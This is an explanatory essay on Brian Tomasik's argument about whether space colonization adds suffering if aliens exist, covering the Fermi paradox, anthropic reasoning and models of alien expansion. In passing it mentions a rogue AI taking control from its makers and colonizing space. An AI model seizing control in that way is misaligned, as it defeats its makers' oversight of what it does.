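# Brian Tomasik on Extraterrestrial Civilizations and Future Suffering

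## Tomasik's question: does colonizing space add suffering if aliens exist?

Brian Tomasik writes essays about ethics, animal welfare and the far future, with the aim of reducing suffering. Since 2011 he has argued that space colonization would probably increase total suffering. Space colonization here means that a civilization or its machines spread to other stars and use the matter and energy there. If nobody else would ever settle our part of the universe, colonization from Earth would fill an empty region with minds, some of which would suffer. But if aliens would settle it anyway, colonization from Earth would only replace theirs, and total suffering might hardly change or might even fall.

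Tomasik studied computer science and worked on Microsoft's Bing search engine from 2009 to 2013, according to his own short biography, *Brian Tomasik*. In 2013 he helped start the Foundational Research Institute, a think tank now called the Center on Long-Term Risk. Two of his essays contain most of his argument about aliens. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, which he began in December 2011 and last updated in July 2019, he asks whether colonizing space would increase or reduce suffering. In *Ranking Explanations of the Fermi Paradox*, on his website Essays on Reducing Suffering, he examines eleven possible reasons why no aliens have been found. In February 2015 he added a final section that uses a different method for choosing among them.

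### Suffering counts, happiness does not

Tomasik's verdict on colonization concerns total suffering only. He grants that colonization would plausibly increase happiness too, and leaves it out of the sum.

Tomasik gives his reasons in *Omelas and Space Colonization*. Omelas is the city in a 1973 story by Ursula K. Le Guin, a paradise that can exist only as long as one child lives in misery in a dark room. Tomasik holds that severe suffering is bad in a way that happiness cannot match. He thinks nonexistence is bad for nobody, so creating new happy beings is not urgent, least of all when miserable ones come along with them. From 2013 he gave happiness no value of its own, but as of 2022 he gave it "a tiny bit", still far too little to compete with extreme suffering.

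A reader who gives happiness and suffering equal weight can accept every prediction Tomasik makes and still reject his conclusion. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) gives the example of a future with 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones. By Tomasik's measure that future is a catastrophe, with roughly a hundred trillion unhappy beings for every human who has ever lived. Someone who thinks a happy life cancels out an equally intense unhappy one will probably call it a triumph, because it has ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz count happiness in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, and they conclude in favour of preventing human extinction.

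Tomasik expects the ratio of suffering to happiness in a real colonized future to be far worse than in Omelas, and he sees a nontrivial chance that suffering would predominate. That should lower these people's enthusiasm for colonization, but it doesn't lead them to his conclusion, because a future can have a real chance of going badly and still be good on average. The existence of aliens also has the opposite significance for them, because less is lost by humanity's absence if someone else would fill the region with happy minds.

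### Four routes to more suffering

Tomasik expects colonization to add suffering even if people keep control of the future rather than being replaced by a rogue AI (an artificial intelligence that takes control from its makers and pursues goals they did not intend). He describes four ways this could happen.

Colonists might spread wild animals by terraforming planets, which means altering them until Earth's organisms can live there, or by sending small capsules of life to distant worlds, which is called directed panspermia. Tomasik thinks nature is full of suffering because so many animals die painfully soon after birth, and he wrote an essay about this possibility, *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?* (2014). But he doubts that terraforming will matter much. It would take at least thousands of years, while he expects human-level digital intelligence within a few hundred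 at most, and digital minds don't need terraformed planets.

Simulations could involve far larger numbers, because almost any planet can become raw material for computers, whether or not it could support life. A civilization that wanted to know what kinds of aliens exist might simulate evolution on many kinds of planet. Its scientists might also simulate organisms that never lived, in order to explore the range of possible minds. Tomasik's most concrete case is military planning. Game-playing programs often use Monte Carlo tree search, a method that plays out many possible continuations of a move and favours the moves that tend to end well. An AI that expected a war could simulate whole battles in a similar way. If accurate results required detailed models of the combatants, the AI would repeatedly create minds and put them through combat.

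Suffering might also occur inside useful software that nobody thinks of as a simulation. Reinforcement learning trains a program through rewards and penalties, and a large computing system might contain huge numbers of components that learn this way. Some might resemble the pain processes in animal brains closely enough for them to be suffering. Tomasik worries that their owners would keep running them because they were profitable, even without wishing them harm.

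The last route is a discovery no one has foreseen, perhaps in physics, neuroscience or philosophy. An argument from option value holds that humanity should survive and keep learning, since it can always stop expanding if expansion proves to be bad. Tomasik replies that this assumes future people would do the right thing. He thinks most people, given a vast new source of computing power, would use it to run more minds. But he allows that some discoveries could only help. He sees perhaps a 10% chance that, on reflection, he would come to see suffering in ordinary physical processes across much of the universe. In that case, an advanced civilization might re-engineer some of those processes without anyone having to give up much.

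Simulations and software lead to suffering only if computer processes can suffer, and Tomasik thinks they can. If a reader believes that only living brains feel pain, little of the argument remains except animal suffering, and Tomasik thinks the part of that caused by terraforming may never matter.

### Starlight and the estimate of 70%

Each of these routes has a counterpart that would lower suffering. Colonists might reduce the suffering of wild animals on other planets or persuade aliens to run gentler simulations. Tomasik expects the harms to outweigh these benefits, and his most general reason is that life that stays on a planet uses only a tiny part of its star's energy. A civilization that collected much more of it could run vastly more computation than biological life does, and unless that computation contained extremely little suffering for its size, total suffering would rise. He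 thinks this would hold even if every planet within reach had suffering animals on it and Earth's descendants were determined to help them all.

Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the sun's light, and living things capture only a small share of that. A civilization that gathered nearly all the sunlight would therefore have about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. Its minds would have to suffer at least two billion times less per unit of energy than Earth's animals do for their total suffering to be no greater.

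This argument isn't decisive, because using more energy doesn't necessarily mean more suffering. Animals evolved pain because it helped them survive, but an engineer might get the same work out of a system that feels nothing, which would put its suffering below any threshold. Still, the argument shows how sure one would have to be that the computation contains no suffering. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 99% chance it contains none and a 1% chance that it contains a thousandth as much per unit of energy as sunlight falling on Earth now supports. The expected suffering is then 0.01 × 0.001 × 2 billion, or 20,000 times what Earth has today.

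Tomasik puts the chance that colonization by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70%. This is a judgement about the probability of net harm, not its size, and it sets aside any bargains between people who want to reduce suffering and people who want to settle space. In a universe without aliens, colonization could remove at most the suffering that already exists, but it could add as much as the energy of the stars allows, so even a 50% chance of harm would make the expected result very bad. If aliens would otherwise fill the same region, however, human colonization could prevent an astronomical amount of suffering as well as cause it. Tomasik says his doubts about how these two amounts compare are a main reason he remains unsure whether colonization is bad on balance.

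If colonizing space probably adds suffering, preventing human extinction might seem harmful, because humans can colonize space only if they survive. Tomasik had earlier taken some comfort in the thought that work against extinction also prevents lesser disasters, which could leave a more brutal society to do the colonizing, but by 21 March 2013 he was less comfortable. In *How to not support extinction-risk reduction* (2013), on the utilitarian forum Felicifia, he worried that even recruiting people to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to do good, could backfire by producing more opponents of extinction. He still gave a 25 to 30% chance that people who care only about suffering ought to support work against extinction.

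### Why only colonizing aliens matter much

Alien microbes would be a great scientific discovery, but they would hardly affect the total suffering Tomasik considers. What happens on a few planets is negligible compared with the effects of a civilization that transforms whole galaxies. Microbes would matter mainly as evidence about how easily life begins.

He is even less interested in radio signals. He is nearly certain that the search for them will never find any, because he expects a civilization at our level of technology to either die out or spread before long. He compares the search with old proposals to draw a giant triangle on the Earth for observers on Mars to see. Within decades people could check for life on Mars without any such signal, so the triangle would have been useful only if the Martians had been at exactly the same technological stage as the people drawing it.

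An expanding civilization would be much harder to miss. It could send out von Neumann probes, machines that build copies of themselves from the material they find. At a tenth of the speed of light, probes could cross the Milky Way in about a million years, not counting stops, and some planets had a head start on Earth of a billion years or more. Very many planets also seem to be places where such a civilization could have arisen. The Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is the puzzle of why, despite this, nobody sees any aliens. Tomasik frames it as the puzzle of why the stars and planets around us are still unused.

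In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) argued that we would know if advanced aliens had settled here. They have not rebuilt most of the asteroid belt or taken apart Jupiter or the sun, and astronomers explain the nearby stars, our galaxy and other galaxies very well by physical processes that involve no intention. Hanson argued that this absence could not be explained by most aliens preferring to stay at home, since a few that didn't would be enough to fill the sky.

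Hanson concluded that something on the way from dead matter to a space-colonizing civilization must be extremely hard. His list of stages starts with a suitable star system and a molecule that can reproduce, followed by simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled organisms, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present position, and finally colonization. Together, the steps along this path form the Great Filter, which makes space-colonizing civilizations rare. At least one step must be much less likely than it looks, but we can't tell which from the lack of any sign of aliens alone. If the hard part is behind us, humanity may be alone and face no comparable obstacle to colonizing space. If it lies ahead, other species have probably reached our stage, and very few or none got further.

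### What would happen otherwise

Tomasik's question depends on the counterfactual effect of colonizing space. This is the difference between the suffering a region would contain if Earth colonized it and the suffering it would contain if Earth did not.

Suppose colonization from Earth would cause 100 units of suffering in our region. If the region would otherwise stay empty, colonization adds 100 units. If aliens were certain to come and would also cause 100 units, it adds none. If they were certain to come and would cause 150, colonization from Earth would reduce suffering by 50 units, and someone with Tomasik's values would have reason to welcome it. But if the same aliens had only a 50% chance of coming, the expected suffering without colonization from Earth would fall to 75 units, and colonization from Earth would again be harmful, adding 25 units.

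Estimating the real figures requires three judgements, made in order. The first is why nobody sees aliens, because the reason for their absence so far is the best guide to how often they arise. The second is how likely it is that some would arrive later if Earth did not colonize. That chance may be high even if our region is empty today, since new stars and planets are still forming. The third is whose colonization would be worse. This hardly matters if the chance of later aliens is close to zero, unless the aliens would be worse by an enormous factor.

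## Choosing among explanations for the absence of aliens

In *Ranking Explanations of the Fermi Paradox*, Tomasik judges each explanation for the absence of aliens by how plausible it is on ordinary evidence, how well it fits anthropic reasoning, and how much suffering we could prevent if it were true. Anthropic reasoning draws conclusions from our existence and our place in space and time. He treats an explanation's relevance to his choices as roughly the product of these three factors.

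Tomasik considers how much suffering we could prevent under each explanation because he is deciding what to plan for. That amount has no bearing on whether the explanation is true. If our efforts would achieve a thousand times as much under an explanation with a 10% probability as under one with a 90% probability, the less likely explanation should carry more weight in his plans.

### Two rules for reasoning from our own existence

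Philosophers disagree about how anthropic reasoning should work, so Tomasik scores each explanation under more than one rule. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were picked at random from the observers of your kind that actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you weight each hypothesis's probability by the number of observers like you that it implies.

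Suppose a coin toss decides how many people exist: one if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. You know only that you are a person. Under SIA, tails is a thousand times as likely as heads. Under SSA, the odds stay even, because a randomly picked observer would be a person either way. If tails instead produces one person and 999 digital minds, and digital minds count as observers of your kind, then heads is a thousand times as likely as tails under SSA, since on tails a random observer would almost certainly be digital. Combining SIA with SSA keeps the odds even, because each result produces exactly one person.

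SSA therefore counts heavily against a future in which humanity fills space with minds, an inference known as the doomsday argument. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, put the number of humans born before people alive today at about 50 billion. If the final total is either 100 billion or 10^20, SSA multiplies the odds of the smaller total by a billion, because a random human would be a billion times likelier to have our place in the order of births if the total were smaller. Tomasik thinks SSA alone is pretty clearly wrong, but he includes it as the most standard approach. His SIA scores are for SIA combined with SSA.

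| Explanation | Plausibility on ordinary evidence | Fit with SSA | Fit with SIA | Suffering we could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare Earth | High | High | Low | High |
| Late filter | Low to medium | High | High | Low |
| Berserker probes kill young civilizations | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Aliens leave the universe untouched | Low | High | Medium | Low |
| Hidden watchers | Low | Low | High | Low |

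Rare Earth is the view that the early filter, the part of the Great Filter before humanity's present stage, is strong. Tomasik finds it astonishing that life arose from chemicals, and he suspects that Earth might never have produced a technological species if the dinosaurs had survived. SSA doesn't count against Rare Earth, since a universe with few people like us would also have few other observers. SIA does count against it, because there would be more people like us if life started easily. The potential impact under Rare Earth is high because colonization from Earth could decide whether a whole region stays empty.

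A late filter would have to stop nearly every civilization after it reached our stage. Tomasik doubts that one exists, because humanity seems robust and he sees no obvious barrier to digital minds settling space. Asteroids and supervolcanoes strike planets independently, so they would miss some civilizations. Even if only 1% of civilizations survived, those would still spread into space. A rogue AI would probably colonize space itself, so it can't explain the absence of aliens. Both anthropic rules favour a late filter, because it allows many species like ours without a vast population of later minds. But if there is a late filter, we have little future suffering to prevent.

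Berserker probes are machines that hunt down young civilizations. They could explain the absence of aliens only if an early civilization built them and Earth has escaped so far by luck. Tomasik thinks a simpler explanation is that life rarely starts. SSA counts against the berserker hypothesis if the killers are numerous, since we would more likely be among them, and SIA counts against it because few species like ours would survive. He rates the possible impact as medium, since humans might develop advanced AI before the probes arrived, though the resulting battle could be ugly.

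Aliens might also prefer to leave the universe untouched. Every civilization would have to share that preference, or one would have to enforce it on the rest with invisible probes, and Tomasik thinks both are far-fetched. The explanation fits SSA because unused stars support few digital minds, and it partly fits SIA because many species could still reach our level. If it is right, humanity would either choose not to expand much or be stopped, so its impact would be small.

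Aliens watching us in secret would need a motive for hiding. Tomasik dismisses fear of humans, since a civilization able to cross space could probably destroy us, and he thinks a rule against interference is too human an idea for most aliens to share. Research is the most sensible motive, but studying us could hardly be worth leaving so many stars unused. The number of watchers counts against this explanation under SSA, while SIA favours it because life could be common. If this explanation is true, we could change little, because an advanced civilization would already be in charge.

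### The early filter against the late filter

Tomasik compares the first two explanations using sample numbers. He starts with the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies about 110 million light-years across that includes our own, because aliens with a billion-year head start travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could not have come from much farther away. By one conservative estimate, the Milky Way has 11 billion potentially habitable Earth-sized planets. The supercluster has about a thousand times as many stars, so he assumes it has 11 trillion such planets.

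If none of those planets has sent out colonists, the chance that a given planet does is at most about one in 11 trillion, or roughly 10^-13. If humanity has a 10% chance of colonizing space from its current stage, then a planet's chance of producing a technological civilization is at most about 10^-12. Tomasik calls this hypothesis EarlyFilter.

Under the rival hypothesis, LateFilter, colonization is impossible for some unknown reason. The steps before our stage can then be much easier, and Tomasik gives a planet a 10^-4 chance of passing them. On ordinary evidence he gives LateFilter a probability of only 10^-3, because he knows of no good reason why colonization would be impossible.

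These figures imply about 11 civilizations at our stage in the supercluster under EarlyFilter and about 1.1 billion under LateFilter. SIA multiplies the odds of LateFilter by the ratio of these numbers, 10^8, which raises them from about one in a thousand to 10^-3 × 10^8, or 10^5 to one. Hanson, who wrote *The Great Filter* before anyone discussed SIA, moved somewhat towards later filters when he learned of this argument.

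Tomasik would still act as if EarlyFilter were true, because he thinks our actions could prevent far more than 10^5 times as much suffering if it is. If suffering grew in proportion to energy, colonizing a single star like the sun would raise the stakes about two billion times. That is 20,000 times what is needed to offset the 10^5-to-1 odds against EarlyFilter, and the supercluster has 200 trillion stars. The 10% chance of colonizing reduces the expected stakes only tenfold. He would therefore plan for humanity colonizing space, even while believing that it probably never will. He adds that doubts about the whole framework should greatly temper this conclusion.

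One such doubt is whether the mere fact that we exist can justify a factor of 10^8, as SIA implies. Philosophers call this the problem of the presumptuous philosopher. Brewer and colleagues imagine a reasoner called Alice who has spent her whole life in a cell and has never seen the sky. She starts by giving equal probability to each order of magnitude for the chance that life arises on a suitable planet. A method that usually agrees with SIA and SSA combined then makes her 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand.

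They reject that result. Under their rule, our existence excludes only hypotheses on which there would probably be no observers anywhere. In a large enough universe, it excludes neither of Tomasik's hypotheses, so the factor of 10^8 disappears. But their rule keeps the doomsday argument, so it doesn't simply restore his original odds.

### Acting for all your copies

In February 2015 Tomasik stopped relying on the anthropic scores and adopted Anthropic Decision Theory (ADT), which the philosopher Stuart Armstrong set out in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011). Under ADT, an agent looks directly for the right decision instead of first calculating an anthropic probability. It keeps ordinary probabilities, identifies every decision linked to its own, and chooses as if it controlled them all. In a large enough universe, for example, other planets may hold people who think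 exactly as you do and therefore make the same decisions.

The standard test case is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she has no memory of the first waking. Suppose that each time she wakes she can buy a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin landed tails. Under ADT, she keeps the probability of tails at one half but notices that on tails she will buy two tickets, so she breaks even at 67 cents a ticket. Under SIA, she would put the probability of tails at two thirds, count only the ticket she is buying now, and pay the same price.

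It is a mistake to count the copies in both the probability and the stakes. If Beauty raised the probability of tails to two thirds and then counted two tickets, she would pay up to 80 cents a ticket. At 75 cents she would gain 50 cents on tails and lose 75 on heads, an average loss of 12.5 cents each time the experiment ran. In Tomasik's example, someone who applied SIA and then multiplied by the number of copies would use the factor of 10^8 twice and favour LateFilter by 10^13 to one instead of 10^5 to one.

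Under ADT, a hypothesis's weight in decisions about the far future is its prior probability times the volume of space colonized by planets that hold copies of you, so a late filter gets no special advantage. Suppose that in one universe 10^-12 of planets produce a technological species and a tenth of those species colonize space, while in another 10^-4 of planets produce one but only one species in a billion colonizes. Both universes have the same number of colonizers. The second has 10^8 times as many Earths, but each Earth is 10^8 times less likely to affect the wider universe. The choice between them therefore depends on prior probability, and Tomasik assigns more of it to the early filter. Extra Earths still strengthen the case for helping people and animals nearby, because every copy of you can do that whether or not its planet ever colonizes.

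He then asks how rare Earth should be. If space is divided into regions as large as one civilization could colonize, and colonizing civilizations are scattered among them at random, the share of space colonized depends on the average number per region. At one per million regions, about a millionth of space is colonized. At one per region, about 63% is, since chance leaves some regions empty. At a thousand per region, nearly all of it is. Raising the average from one per million regions to one per region therefore multiplies the combined influence of your copies by about 630,000, while raising it from there to a thousand per region multiplies it by only 1.6.

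When most of space is already full, more civilizations add almost no influence, and Tomasik thinks such crowding is unlikely anyway. Extreme rarity can outweigh moderate rarity only if its prior probability is hundreds of thousands of times higher. Such a prior is hard to defend when so little is known. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, a summary of his 2018 paper with Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, Anders Sandberg estimates that the rate at which life forms is uncertain by 100 orders of magnitude or more. Someone who spread their belief evenly over 100 orders of magnitude would give each one 1%, so all the others together could be at most 99 times as likely as any one of them.

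This reasoning leads Tomasik to what he calls moderate Rare Earth, the view that we should act as if Earth is rare within the Virgo Supercluster, with similar planets probably not very far beyond the region we could expect to colonize. The conclusion depends on counting what all your copies achieve. Someone who counted only the effects of one particular planet would act as if Earth were extremely rare. Moderate Rare Earth is a rule for choosing where to put one's efforts, so it provides no new evidence that aliens are there.

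### Is the origin of life the hard part?

The prior probability of Rare Earth depends on biology. Sandberg and his co-authors found that the lack of visible aliens should lower estimates of how often life and intelligence arise much more than estimates of how long civilizations last, because the first are uncertain by at least 100 orders of magnitude and the second by about seven. This supports Tomasik's preference for an early filter, but doesn't show which step is hard.

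Tomasik leans towards the view that aliens are absent because life rarely begins. Organic compounds are common even on comets, so the ingredients seem easy to make, and once life began on Earth it advanced fairly fast compared with the planet's lifetime. He suggests that life may start soon where conditions are right and never elsewhere, which would explain how it could be rare despite having begun quickly on Earth.

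The existence of life on Earth may be little help in judging how common life is. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that observers must find themselves on a planet where life began, however rarely that happens. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) describes a challenge from Whitmire, who holds that Earth before life was a representative planet of its type, so the fact that life began here is informative.

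The date at which life began on Earth is also evidence of how quickly life tends to start, but it is subject to a selection effect. If intelligence takes about four billion years to evolve and Earth stays habitable for little more than five, then life must have begun early on any planet with observers. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) accounts for this effect. With the best current dates, its minimum odds in favour of a fast origin are the lifespan of Earth's biosphere divided by twice the delay between the first oceans and the first evidence of life. Fossils from 3.7 billion years ago, 0.7 billion years after the first oceans, give odds of about 4 to 1. A recent study dates the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago, which cuts the delay to 0.2 billion years and raises the odds to 13 to 1.

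Kipping warns that the new date may not hold up and that Earth-like conditions may be rare. The second possibility is consistent with Tomasik's view, since he already expects life to start quickly in the right conditions. The obstacle to life would then be the scarcity of suitable planets rather than the chemistry that starts it.

Odds of 13 to 1 are also modest beside the range of possible rates. Brewer and colleagues find that life's early start does not rule out pessimistic views. With their illustrative figures of 0.5 billion years for the first life and a 10-billion-year window, the best-fitting rate makes the early date only about seven times as likely as a rate close to zero does. *Cometary impacts an unlikely pathway towards the origins of life on Earth* (2026) cites analyses that support anything from 10^-3 to 10^3 origins per billion years. Even at the bottom of that range, about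 one suitable planet in 200 would produce life within five billion years, which is far too many for this step to supply a filter of 10^-12. But when the evidence barely distinguishes between low rates, the bottom of the range depends heavily on the analyst's initial assumptions.

Carter noticed that humans appeared late in Earth's habitable period and inferred that our evolution required at least one "hard step", a change so unlikely that most planets run out of time for it. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) suggest an alternative with no hard steps, in which humans arrived late because Earth's surface took billions of years to become habitable for complex life.

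A step is usually considered hard because it happened only once, but they argue that this is weak evidence. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without a trace, or the first to succeed may have crowded out later ones. Life could have begun ten or more times with only one line surviving. Life also eventually filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which it had started. They present this as a testable alternative to the older model and do not claim to have refuted it.

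If they are right, Tomasik loses some of the biological support for an early filter, and a late filter becomes more plausible. Rare Earth could still hold in another form, though, because planets that stay habitable long enough for those conditions to develop might be very uncommon. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) defends the opposing view, presenting the genetic code and symbolic language as bottlenecks. Sandberg similarly suggests that many worlds could have life with a genetic system too rigid ever to produce intelligence, so intelligence could be extremely rare even if life is common.

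### What the searches have found

Tomasik says that discovering life on another planet could significantly disrupt his view. If that life had begun independently, it would be very hard to believe that the origin of life is difficult enough to be the main filter. Life found on Mars would need more careful interpretation, since rocks might have carried life between Mars and Earth.

Scientists have made no such discovery on Mars or any more distant planet. In September 2025 NASA announced a potential biosignature, a feature that life might have produced, in a Martian rock called Cheyava Falls. Space Daily's *In September 2025, NASA announced that a Perseverance sample* (2026) ranks it among the strongest such claims from Mars, but not as a detection of life. Researchers have since reported that the Perseverance rover detected organic material hundreds of times in two mudstones (Gohd, 2026, *Did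 NASA just find evidence of ancient life on Mars?*). *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock* (Inyama, 2026) reports that ordinary chemistry could have made the molecules, and that only samples returned to Earth can settle whether life did.

The best-known candidate outside the solar system is K2-18b, a planet about 120 light-years away. The James Webb Space Telescope detected a possible trace of dimethyl sulfide there, which on Earth comes overwhelmingly from ocean life. Parolari (2026), in *El James Webb parecía haber encontrado en K2-18b la señal química*, reports that independent teams have not confirmed the detection and that the signal can vanish depending on how astronomers process the data. In August, Brown (2026), in *On Earth, dimethyl sulfide is produced overwhelmingly by life in the oceans*, still described both the molecule's presence and its possible origin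 as unsettled. None of these results gives much reason to revise the odds that the origin of life is difficult.

Tomasik was nearly certain that radio searches would never find an alien signal, and so far they haven't. But this only weakly supports his view. Mills and colleagues note that most researchers in the field are not puzzled by the silence, because they have searched so little of the search space. A galaxy with a modest number of broadcasting civilizations would probably have looked just as quiet. A confirmed signal from a civilization like ours would be much more informative, because it would undermine his assumption that such civilizations soon either die out or spread.

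## Estimating whether aliens would colonize later if Earth did not

The Fermi paradox concerns whether aliens exist now. In the last section of *Ranking Explanations of the Fermi Paradox*, Tomasik suggests that this may matter less than whether they will ever exist, since his decision depends on the whole future.

### One civilization every ten billion years

Tomasik uses round numbers to relate E, the chance that a space-colonizing civilization arises in our region in a 10-billion-year period, to P, the chance that aliens colonize the region if Earth does not. Life has been possible for about 10 billion years, and stars will keep forming for another 1 to 100 trillion. He picks 10 trillion, which gives a thousand such periods. He also assumes that civilizations can keep appearing throughout, and that the first to colonize the region holds it for good.

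P is then 1 − (1 − E)^1000. This makes P practically 1 if E is 0.01, 63% if E is 0.001, about 10% if E is 0.0001, and one in a billion if E is 10^-12. Before looking at the evidence, Tomasik thinks E could easily be 1, 0.001 or 10^-12.

His evidence is that a civilization that looks set to colonize space appeared here within the first 10 billion years. This was certain to happen if E is 1, but had only a one in a thousand chance if E is 0.001. Someone who initially thought these two values equally likely should now be more than 99.9% confident that E is 1, and should expect aliens to colonize if Earth does not.

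Tomasik doesn't accept a figure that high. In practice he wouldn't put P above about 70% (a separate judgement from his 70% chance that colonization does net harm), because his inputs, his priors and the model itself are all uncertain, and Earth looks alone. He also doubts that the two values of E should start with equal probability. Suppose the difficulty of starting life alone limited our region to one civilization per 10 billion years. E could then be 1 only if every later step were easy, whereas an E of 0.001 would leave a factor of a thousand to divide among the later steps in many ways.

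The calculation also treats our existence as evidence that civilizations are common, although observers always find themselves where a civilization arose. If our existence doesn't count as evidence, the only evidence left is that we arose early. A region that gets a single civilization has roughly a one in a thousand chance of getting it in the first of a thousand periods, whether E is 0.001 or 10^-12, so the evidence against rarity is never stronger than about a thousand to one. That is still strong evidence, but its strength depends entirely on there being a thousand periods.

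### How many planets are still to come

Tomasik also considers the rival hypothesis that life arises early or not at all. This fits our early arrival as well as E = 1 does, but it implies that nobody will replace us. He finds it reasonable for a single planet, by analogy with a program that has searched for a solution for 10 billion years and found nothing. Such a program is probably badly written and will never find one. The hypothesis is harder to defend for all planets, because new ones keep forming and life hasn't yet had a chance to arise on them.

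This reply depends on a steady supply of new planets, which may not exist. In 2016 a molecular biologist blogging as thegreatatuin argued that star formation has been declining exponentially for most of the universe's history, and that about 90% of the stars that will ever exist have already formed. Tomasik concedes that this seems to undercut his argument.

Behroozi and Peeples (2015), in *On The History and Future of Cosmic Planet Formation*, are more optimistic about future planets. They find that Earth formed after about 80% of the similar planets that exist today. But when Earth formed, only 8% of the gas around galaxies had turned into stars. If the rest eventually cools and forms stars, Earth formed before at least 92% of the similar planets that will ever exist. The blogger objects that not all of that gas will form stars. Reworking some of their numbers, he finds that Earth formed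 after 72% of all planetary systems that will ever exist, or after 51% if planets need a minimum level of heavy elements.

Even the 92% figure implies only about a dozen planets in total for each one that formed by Earth's time, far short of Tomasik's thousand periods. Many of those planets would also be useless to a latecomer trying to settle our neighbourhood. Behroozi and Peeples expect most of them to form between 100 billion and a trillion years from now, when the expansion of space will have carried other galaxies out of sight. For the Milky Way and Andromeda, which will merge, they estimate that only about 61% of planets form after Earth.

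They also conclude that there is at most an 8% chance that ours is the only civilization the universe will ever have. They assume that ours was the first and assign equal prior probability to each order of magnitude for the total number, N. The probability of exactly N civilizations is then 0.08 × 0.92^(N−1), which gives 8% for N = 1 and an average N of 12.5.

Tomasik thinks this overlooks a selection effect. If the probability of intelligent life on a planet is 10^-21, 10^-100 or 10^-1000, any region that has a civilization will have exactly one. Only a narrow range of probabilities gives about ten. So for people who already exist, a total of one starts out far more probable than a total of ten. By Behroozi and Peeples's formula, a date as early as ours is only about five times as likely with ten civilizations as with one. If one started out a hundred times as probable as ten, it would still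 be about twenty times as probable after accounting for our early date. Tomasik adds that their argument may still hold for someone who plans for the worlds where civilizations like ours are common, as Anthropic Decision Theory (ADT) recommends.

### Latecomers can reach less

Even if aliens arrive eventually, they may not take everything that Earth could have taken. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so each year more galaxies move beyond the reach of any probe. Lukas Finnveden calculates that a civilization that arose 5 billion years ago could have reached 2.7 times the volume that we can, while one that arises 10 billion years from now will reach only 15% of what we can. After about 100 billion years, colonists will be confined to their own group of galaxies. Ours, the Local Group, has a little over 50 galaxies, most of them dwarfs.

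Tomasik illustrates the effect with a large square that represents everything Earth could colonize, divided into 16 small squares. If each small square has a 10% chance of producing a colonizing civilization, the chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. If space were not expanding, that civilization could spread everywhere, and about 81% of the large square would be colonized on average. If expansion confines each civilization to its own small square, the average is 10%.

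Aliens can therefore be likely to come even if they would take only a small fraction of the space. Tomasik's P is the probability that they come, but the suffering that colonization from Earth would displace depends on the fraction they take. The two numbers are close only when civilizations are common enough to fill nearly every small square.

### Finnveden's simulation

In 2019 Finnveden published a simulation that estimates the fraction directly, and credited Tomasik's essay as a major source of inspiration. Star formation in the model keeps declining along its past trend, so the estimate doesn't rely on trillions of years of new stars. Planet formation lags star formation by about 2 billion years, because planets need heavy elements made by earlier stars. Finnveden took this delay from Lineweaver's *Cosmological Constraints on Terrestrial Planet Formation* (2001), which estimates that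 the average Earth-like planet is 1.8 billion years older than Earth. Civilizations in the simulation typically take about 4.5 billion years to appear, as ours did, and then spread at 80% of the speed of light.

On these assumptions, colonizers from about 1.74 × 10^16 planets would have had time to reach our galaxy by now, and apparently none did. Let f be the chance that a planet produces colonizers able to cross between galaxies. If f were 10^-15, the chance that our galaxy would still be untouched would be about one in 36 million. If f were 10^-18, our galaxy would almost certainly be untouched. So the lack of visitors rules out high values of f but doesn't help us distinguish between low ones.

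Counting copies raises the estimate. Under either the self-indication assumption (SIA) or ADT, a world with ten times as many civilizations like ours gets about ten times the weight. Combined with the evidence that our galaxy is untouched, this favours values of f near 1 divided by 1.74 × 10^16, at which the expected number of colonizers from all the planets that could have sent one is 1. The median estimate of f is 3.9 × 10^-17. On this estimate, colonizers are roughly as common as they can be without making their absence here surprising.

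Finnveden then tracks about 100,000 points, representing some 400 billion galaxies, until 60 billion years after the Big Bang. Each point goes to the first civilization to reach it. At the median f, probes from Earth are first to reach only 0.5% of the reachable universe (the region they could ever reach as space expands), and other civilizations would eventually have taken almost all of that if Earth had not. Lower values of f give Earth a much larger share. In the weighted average over all values of f, Earth is first to about 5% of the reachable universe. Without Earth, other civilizations would have settled 64% of that share, and the remaining 36% would have stayed empty.

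The 64% depends surprisingly little on the number of planets. *Semi-empirical Estimates of the Cosmic Planet Formation Rate* (Lapi, Boco and colleagues, 2024) estimates that there are a few times 10^17 habitable Earths older than ours within the region whose light has had time to reach us. If there were ten times as many planets at every date, the absence of visitors would imply that each was ten times less likely to produce a civilization, and the estimated number of civilizations would stay the same. Timing matters more. The figure falls to 49% if planets formed early and civilizations developed fast, and rises to 81% if both came late. In the comments on the post, Finnveden gave a wider range of 30% to 95% and named the feasibility of travel between galaxies as a main remaining doubt.

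### Grabby aliens

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They model "grabby" civilizations, which expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the space they control. They assume that intelligence requires several hard steps, and that the chance of completing n steps grows with the nth power of the available time. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce a civilization. Since small stars can shine for trillions of years, most civilizations should arise long after ours. They calculate that more than 99% of advanced life appears after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

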